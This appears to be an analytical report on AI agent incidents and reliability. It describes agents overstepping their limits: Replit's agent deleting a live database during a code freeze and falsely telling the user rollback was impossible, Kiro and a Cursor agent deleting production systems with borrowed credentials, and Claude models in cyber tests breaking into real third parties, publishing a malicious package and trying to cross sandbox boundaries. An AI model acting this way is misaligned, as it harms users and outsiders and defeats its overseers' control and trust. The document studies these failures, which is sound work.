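The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that Replit could not roll back a database and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin didn't know whether the agent had made this up or was unaware of the recovery options. Some evidence supports the second explanation. SaaStr reports that Replit later gave its agent mandatory access to the company's documentation, which suggests that the agent had been answering questions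 about Replit from general knowledge. Either way, a user who believed the agent would have permanently lost recoverable data.

Lemkin got the data back but lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company offered a refund, began separating development and production databases automatically, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr says separate databases would have prevented the deletion "entirely". They would have protected the live records, but the agent would still have disobeyed the freeze and deleted whatever existed only in the development copy.

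### Amazon's account and the press account

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to it. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them, with the same permissions. Such changes normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers did not ask for it.

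Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a spokesperson who placed the region in mainland China and added that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, unless users configure it otherwise. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

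| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | An agent chose to delete and rebuild a live system | A misconfigured role gave an engineer too much access |
| Part played by AI | Central, according to employees | A "coincidence" |
| Missing safeguard | Approval by a second person | Correct access controls, and later mandatory peer review |
| Size | 13 hours | "Extremely limited", one service in one region |

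The two accounts differ less than their tone suggests. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro chose the deletion, and the newspaper also reported the excessive permissions, but they disagree about which to call the cause. Amazon mainly argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The misconfigured role would have let a person delete the environment too, but that doesn't mean a person would have done so. Most tools delete a live system only when someone tells them to, whereas here the agent reportedly made the decision.

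Neither account makes clear whether the engineer approved a permission request from Kiro or had switched those requests off. If the engineer clicked "yes", a person made the final decision and Amazon's phrase "user error" is apt. If the requests were off, nobody reviewed the plan. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in the recent outages engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests the requests were off. Amazon's internal postmortem would show which happened, but the company has not released it.

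The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon assistant, Amazon Q Developer. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although it had earlier told the Financial Times that "in both instances" the cause was user error. Both statements can be true if the earlier incident affected only an internal system, and Amazon did say that no "customer facing" service was involved. Fortune (2026) reports that a few months later Amazon gave much the same explanation for the outdated-wiki incident.

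Amazon responded by training staff and requiring peer review for production access. Peer review would catch a bad plan whether a person or the agent wrote it, so the company could adopt it without admitting any fault in the agent.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, for a routine task in the staging environment. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found its credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's database. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database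 in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This account can't be verified, but it fits the task the agent had been given. The agent also cited a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a request to a hosting company. A careful programmer would have seen that it applied anyway, and would have asked before using a token stored for another purpose.

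Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway's page didn't warn him that it could also delete data. He writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", or able to do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account-wide scope, but concedes that the page did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token confined to the staging environment would have protected the live database. But Crane presumably needed to manage the domains of his live service, and a token confined to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. To prevent that, Railway would have had to offer a token that could only manage domains.

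The request also took effect at once. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but deletions through the API, the interface for programs, had no such delay. The reply to sungkhum's question on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirmed that the dashboard's grace period existed before the incident and that the company had now extended it to the API. Abdelwahab calls the route that the agent used a "legacy endpoint". Railway had built the grace period for human users, but the agent used a route meant for scripts, which until then had deleted only what a programmer told them to.

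Railway's ordinary backups were deleted with the volume, and the newest copy that Crane could restore himself was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from Crane's client firms, which had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway turned out to have separate offsite copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre. On 27 April its chief executive told Crane that the data was safe, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane suggested in his post a little over a day after the deletion, but the firms had already gone a weekend without their records.

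Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises guardrails in its documentation that can stop commands from destroying production systems. Nobody has explained why they did not stop this one. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", so limits have to be in the token and the server. Railway's changes follow the same idea. Abdelwahab recommends the company's MCP server, where users choose which projects an agent may touch, tokens expire quickly and the agent has a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent there can't "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool. An agent that finds an old account-wide token on the disk can also bypass the MCP server, as the PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard. The 48-hour delay is more robust because it works whichever token the agent finds.

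### Applying the counterfactual test

Narrower permissions reduce the harm from almost any mistake, so if the counterfactual test counted every permission that made a mistake worse as a fault, nearly all accidents with agents would be hybrid failures. A reasonable baseline is the access that the work required. A token for managing domains doesn't need permission to delete databases, and an agent building a program doesn't need permission to overwrite live records. By this standard, Replit's shared database and Railway's immediate deletion count as faults even though the software worked as its designers intended. Someone who uses "bug" only for code that departs from its design would call both design errors, and would classify the two incidents as model errors made worse by poor design.

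With that baseline, the five incidents come out as follows.

| Incident | Only the software or permission fault corrected | Only the model replaced by a careful person | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana, May–June 2025 | No data crosses between organisations | The same exposure | Pure bug, on the public evidence |
| Copilot, early 2026 | Labelled emails stay out of the answers | Probably the same, unless the label was visible | Pure bug, most likely |
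| Replit, July 2025 | The agent wipes a development copy and the live records survive | No deletion during the freeze, and no false claim about rollback | Hybrid |
| Kiro, December 2025 | AWS refuses the deletion | Probably a less drastic repair, though Kiro's instructions are not public | Probably hybrid |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway refuses the deletion, or Crane reverses it within 48 hours | The person reports the credential mismatch and deletes nothing | Hybrid |

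## Test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet

Tests of a model's hacking ability rely on isolation to limit damage, rather than on the narrow permissions used in a working product, because testers instruct the model to break into systems. Between January and July 2026, four Claude models took such tests on machines that Anthropic believed were offline but that were connected to the internet. All four gained access to systems belonging to real third parties.

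### An open connection and a false statement

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), an outside company called Irregular built the environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection open without either noticing. In every run, Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in released products, because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do unaided.

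The configuration error therefore let the models reach real systems and made a sentence in their context false. A model that reached a live website had reason to think the site could not be real, because of what the people running the test had told it.

Anthropic investigated after OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Claude models, by contrast, used a route that was already open. OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) names Meta alongside both companies, and The Indian Express reported a similar disclosure by Google in September 2026.

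Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found three incidents the next day among 141,006 test runs. By 30 July it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The search had missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

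### What the models took their targets to be

The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it took the real systems to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access to the company's system |
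| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Other contestants' targets, inside a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its fictional target without finding the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it called the website and users real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. The model eventually recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason.

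Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Early in the run it reasoned that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections, and partly because the system clock correctly showed the year as 2026. It spent most of the run trying to open an account and at one point looked for money to buy a phone number.

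The package was online for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. Mythos 5 interpreted these systems as scripted actors in the exercise and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. It was preparing another malicious package when the session ended.

After 24 hours, the environment automatically shut down the machine assigned to the internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. The model then looked for other targets. It spent around 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it had found was real, ran tests, and concluded that it was a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then broke into a neighbouring system. Later it saw the name of a company it recognised, declared the system out of scope and stopped the attack.

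### The run that could not be abandoned

The January incident began when the early version of Opus 4.6 mistakenly gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. The model recognised this and issued the command for abandoning the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run.

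After the first command failed, the model looked for other ways to reach the flag and found the open internet connection. It entered a third party's machine, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. If the first command had worked, the run would have ended before any of this happened.

A careful person who couldn't quit would still have had no reason to attack a stranger's computer, because they could have reported that the exercise was broken and done nothing else with the remaining turns. The model never described its surroundings as simulated, so it did not have Mythos 5's excuse. It described its attacks as aimed at the exercise in 87% of its blocks of reasoning and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in 1%. Anthropic has studied this run less closely than the others and considers it the least worrying, largely because the model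 tried to stop.

An experiment with the internal research model gives some idea of how much a working exit can help. Anthropic replayed the model's run from around the point where its target went down, with an added instruction saying that it could use a command to end a broken task. The model had to give a valid reason but would face no penalty. It abandoned the task within four turns in every replay. In replays from the later point where it had deliberated about whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns only 40% of the time. The edit also changed the wording of the task, so the command may not explain all of the effect. But the timing seems important, since by the later point the model had found something else to do.

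### From an operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it acknowledged that the line between the two isn't sharp. It argued that the models had done what the exercise asked, and that the prompt had led them, "arguably reasonably", to a false belief. It already thought that Mythos 5 had gone further than a well-behaved model should. It was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped unprompted.

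A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes both problems in detail. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means continuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. The company still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but now said the error had exposed misalignment that its pre-release testing had missed.

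Anthropic conceded that in July it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the company had largely taken this at face value. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can accept the model's false belief in the same way.

The July example also looks less reassuring now. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model from the moment it recognised the real company, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance (1 − 0.945¹⁰) of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions depend heavily on earlier ones, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

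### The same evidence, with and without its context

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run individually, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly reached that conclusion for about 1% of the results, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%. For the internal research model, during its long deliberation, the shares judged to be signs of a real system were 66% in isolation and 31% in the run.

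There are good reasons for part of this gap. The copies judged each result without seeing the prompt, whose false statement about internet access would have affected how the original model interpreted the results. The researchers also asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had a flag to find and did not have to comment.

But a strong initial belief should give way as evidence accumulates. If each sign of a real internet is k times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, and the signs are independent, then after n signs

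odds that it is real = initial odds × kⁿ

Suppose the prompt justified odds of 1,000 to 1 against the internet being real, and each sign was only twice as likely with a real internet as with a simulated one. After 10 signs the odds would be about even, and after 20 they would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour. These numbers are invented, and the signs were not independent, because an elaborate replica would produce many of them at once. Mythos 5 could therefore reasonably have changed its mind much more slowly, but it grew more confident that the internet was simulated, which the signs did not justify.

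Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. This fell to roughly 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400. The false statement had been in the prompt from the beginning, so it can't easily explain a decline that came after the model had chosen its plan. The decline seems to me better evidence of bias than the more striking comparison of 79% with 1%.

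The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that the operators would not see its reply, against 13% without that assurance. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Acknowledgement rose from near zero to about 40% after the harness compacted the conversation a second time. This might mean that the model's accumulated reasoning had been sustaining the belief, although the first compaction had no such effect. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found hints of unspoken doubt, but considers the results inconclusive.

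### Changing what the model sees

Questioning a model shows only what it will say, so Anthropic also edited the transcripts, replayed the model from the edited point and recorded what it did. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that the repository looked like the real one, or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

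This result is the hardest to reconcile with the July diagnosis. If the false belief had caused the behaviour, weakening the belief should have reduced the behaviour. A careful person who thought there was a fair chance they were attacking strangers would stop and check.

When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder from the user that only the named systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in the context, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed it.

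Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, and a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed its behaviour. It engaged with the site in about 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced engagement to about 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. When asked whether it had authorisation, the model said yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system.

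These replays support a change Anthropic had already made to its rules for testers. Prompts must now state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false and misleads the model, but the instruction still applies.

Anthropic acknowledges that its replay method has weaknesses. A replay begins with a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, and a model may continue them partly for that reason. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tool results. Language models graded most of the outputs, and people could check only some of the grades. The company therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

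### Replications from the start

Anthropic built exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, to avoid starting from another model's transcript. An AI auditor ran the exercises and simulated the outside world. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

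This is an improvement on Mythos 5, and Anthropic presents it as an improvement in its newer models. But Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than the start of a steady decline. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, and Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%.

The percentages probably overstate how often the models would do this elsewhere. The auditor actively tried to elicit bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. More fundamentally, in every severely harmful run, the model had said it believed the environment, or at least the people in it, to be fake, and it was right. A language model wrote the human characters' messages, which may have revealed the simulation. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly detects a simulation is less dangerous than the figures suggest, unless it also makes the mistake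 that Mythos 5 made.

A second set of simulations involved ordinary software work that the model could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, according to Anthropic's chart, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try. This milder kind of recklessness evidently occurs outside hacking exercises and in more than one model.

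### Faults in training

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but some of what it found traces back to faulty software. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks. In some of those tasks, a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried whatever else it could, such as guessing passwords. The websites in training really were simulated. The excuse became less common as training went on, so the tasks don't seem to have consistently rewarded it. Anthropic still suspects that so much practice in simulations inclines its models to assume they are in one when they are unsure.

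The company had also developed deliberately impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without, and released the version without them, which its staff found more usable. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

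This makes software bugs harder to separate from model errors. A disposition learned partly from broken training tasks is part of the model by the time it is tested, so repairing the test environment will not remove it. But engineers can reduce it by repairing the training environments, which is ordinary software work.

### Both diagnoses under the counterfactual test

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, because the models reached the internet through an open route and needed no special skill. Mythos 5 often tried to leave its simulated sandbox, so the isolation would have had to withstand some escape attempts. Even so, without the configuration error, there would very probably have been no harm to outsiders.

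That does not make the July diagnosis sufficient, because the test also covers what would have happened if a better decision-maker had faced the same error. The incidents don't show this well, since the models had different exercises and saw different evidence. Anthropic's replays give a better comparison, because the company gave several models the same transcript, ending just before a harmful step, and recorded how often each one declined to take it. The figures are approximate.

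| Transcript | Original model declined (%) | Opus 5 declined (%) | Mythos 5.1 declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23 | 100 | 85 |
| Internal research model | Near 0 | Near 0 | 75 |
| Opus 4.7 | 17 | Just under 50 | 82 |

With the same configuration error and the same evidence, outcomes differed greatly between models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original models, because Anthropic chose moments when each was about to do harm. That selection can't explain the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the internal model's transcript, since neither of them wrote it. Opus 5's results also show that a model can be very cautious in one situation and not at all cautious in another.

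A separate case suggests that Mythos 5 can behave this way even without being told something false about its network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI counted 10 such runs out of 122 across all the models, so the other models had only one in 79 runs. All the models had the same challenge and the same access, so the difference presumably comes mostly from the model itself.

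However, AISI's case is not clear evidence of recklessness. Its researchers had not told the models to avoid the internet, and in August they were unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and that the alignment failures still need explaining.

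All four Anthropic incidents are therefore hybrid failures. The harness contributed most in January, when it kept running the model after the model had output a request to stop. The model contributed most in the Mythos 5 run, where its actions stayed the same as evidence of danger grew stronger, although its written output changed.

### METR's investigation

Nearly all the evidence about these four incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models and ran the tests. The September diagnosis is slightly more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic's models than the July one. Anthropic has published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run but not of the others.

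METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings. Two other METR publications from the autumn could be mistaken for the results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

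## How faults grow over long tasks and across many copies

The Claude models in those tests worked for many hours per run. A longer task gives faults more chances to occur and more later steps to affect. When many copies of an agent are running, one shared fault can also make them all fail at once.

### Fifty steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability p, errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of success is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 50, it is 60.5%.

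Suppose that a tool also returns a degraded result in 2% of steps, and that such a result misleads the model 27.8% of the time. Kaynar and colleagues found this rate of fabrication when agents received partial or malformed data and repeated the call at most once. Each step then carries an extra risk of 0.02 × 0.278, or about 0.56%, and the chance of success falls to (0.99 × 0.9944)⁵⁰, or about 45.8%.

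These figures are only illustrative, because the 1% and 2% are invented and the 27.8% describes whole runs by mostly older models, not single steps. If the model improves so that p falls to 0.1% but the software stays the same, the formula gives a 95.1% chance of success without the tool fault and 72.0% with it, so the tool fault now causes most of the failures. A better model would avoid these failures only if it also became better at rejecting bad results.

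The formula assumes that agents never recover. An agent that corrects half of its mistakes in time has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step, which raises the success rate from 60.5% to 77.8%. The formula is also inaccurate when steps are correlated, as when one mistake makes the next more likely or a broken tool affects many steps in a row.

### Two faults together

If H(b, m) in the counterfactual test is the probability of harm, the interaction between the bug (b) and the model's contribution (m) is

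I = H(1, 1) − H(1, 0) − H(0, 1) + H(0, 0)

The quantity I is the probability of harm with both faults, minus the probability with each fault alone, plus the probability with neither. If I is zero, the effects of the two faults add up. If I is positive, the two faults together raise the probability of harm by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Two versions of the office assistant show the difference. In the first, the mail connector sometimes sends a message twice, and the model sometimes picks the wrong contact. In the second, the calendar connector's token can edit every calendar in the firm, and the model sometimes misreads "my Tuesday meeting" as the all-staff meeting. The percentages are invented.

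| Chance of harm per request | Duplicate emails and wrong contacts | Broad token and misread meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Bug only | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Model error only | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Both | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Interaction | 0 | 4.6 points |

The email faults are independent, so their risks add (ignoring the rare request that suffers both). The calendar faults cause harm mainly when they occur together, because the calendar service refuses most misdirected edits when the token is narrow, and a careful model seldom tries to edit the wrong calendar even when the token is broad.

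No single accident with the emails needs both faults. But both products would pass the counterfactual test if someone applied it only to overall rates, since 3.1% is higher than both 2.1% and 1.1%. The interaction distinguishes a product whose problems combine from one with two unrelated problems.

Measuring it requires all four conditions, and few experiments include them all. For example, Gurram's paired runs compare the same model with and without a wrong argument, so they estimate H(1, 1) − H(0, 1) but not the other difference.

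The measured interaction can also depend on the scale used. In the fifty-step example, the model's own mistakes alone would ruin 39.5% of tasks, misleading results alone 24.3%, and both together 54.2%. The combined figure is 9.6 points below the sum of the other two, an interaction of −9.6 points, even though the causes are independent, because a task that has already failed can't fail again. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a similar problem. Doubling the length of a task lowered accuracy on the early steps by 9.5 points for chained calculations and 3.6 points for separate ones, but in log-odds the drop was larger for separate ones, and Zhao called the comparison inconclusive.

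### Do agents have a half-life?

METR, the evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length here means how long a skilled person needs, not how long the agent takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's early results fit a very simple rule in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

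S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The rule predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. The fit is looser across models. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while a constant failure rate implies about three times.

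Ord thought the constant-rate fit suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But in February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), which has one more parameter. The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. The estimate of k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

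The curves give similar predictions near the 50% horizon but very different ones at the reliability that dangerous actions require. For an agent with a half-life of 10 hours, a constant failure rate predicts 99% success on tasks of up to about 9 minutes. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 lowers that limit to about 31 seconds. A third curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

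A falling curve also doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing. The other half are hard, and the chance is 30%. The agent then completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. It looks as if 40% of runs fail in the first hour and only 25% of the remaining runs fail in the second. But the failure rate within each kind of task stayed the same, and the overall rate fell because most of the hard runs had already failed. Zhao proves a general version of this point, which Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025.

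An agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

Zhao also tested the step formula's assumption that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to calculate a chain of numbers in which each depended on the last. It got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to 48 steps. gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task than on the same steps alone.

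For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. So p can rise with n, and an estimate of p from short tests would be too low for long tasks. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and presented the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the short-task level. However, both models are small, and the tasks involved no tools.

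### Whether mistakes cause more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's earlier errors cause new ones. Models were given a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

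To check whether the longer context alone explained this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

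Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at handling errors in their history. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with hundreds of billions of parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy fell as errors entered it. The exceptions were versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, which stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may explain the result. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped the other models, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on older information.

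If this carries over to agentic products, a software bug could keep doing harm after engineers fix it, because the wrong answers it caused would still be in the context. Sinha and colleagues altered the model's own answers, not tool results, so their experiment supports this only indirectly.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) is less encouraging than the result for reasoning models. It reports that models do worse with more wrong answers in their context, even when those answers are chosen at random. Training on prompts with artificial errors restored much of the lost accuracy but did not always help models correct their own mistakes over several turns.

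*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs on programming, computer-use and science tasks by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. In programming, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

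This shows that errors cluster, but not that one causes the next. The errors weren't inserted deliberately, so a hard task or a missing program could have caused several in a row. At the programming rates, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 8.6% of 50-step runs would contain none, but with clustering about 21.8% would. Estimating from the average error rate alone therefore underestimates both how often runs are flawless and how long the series of errors are in runs that go wrong.

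Recovery depended heavily on the environment. Programming agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they made a mistake, since a failing test often exposed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A bug that suppresses an error message would remove the feedback that agents need to recover.

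An agent may not use a correction even when it is in the context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Agents often changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. A language model classified the runs without a human check, so the exact counts may be inaccurate.

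### A thousand copies

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure each day. The failures may be independent, or they may all come from one bug that has a 0.1% chance per day of affecting every agent.

| On a given day | Independent failures | One shared bug |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no agent fails | 36.8% | 99.9% |
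| Chance that 10 or more fail | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Effectively zero | 0.1% |

Engineers call the second case a common-cause failure. The expected number of failures is the same, but the worst case is much worse and harder to predict. The company with independent failures deals with about one a day and can learn from them, while the company with the shared bug has a 69% chance of going a whole year without any and could easily mistake that for evidence of safety.

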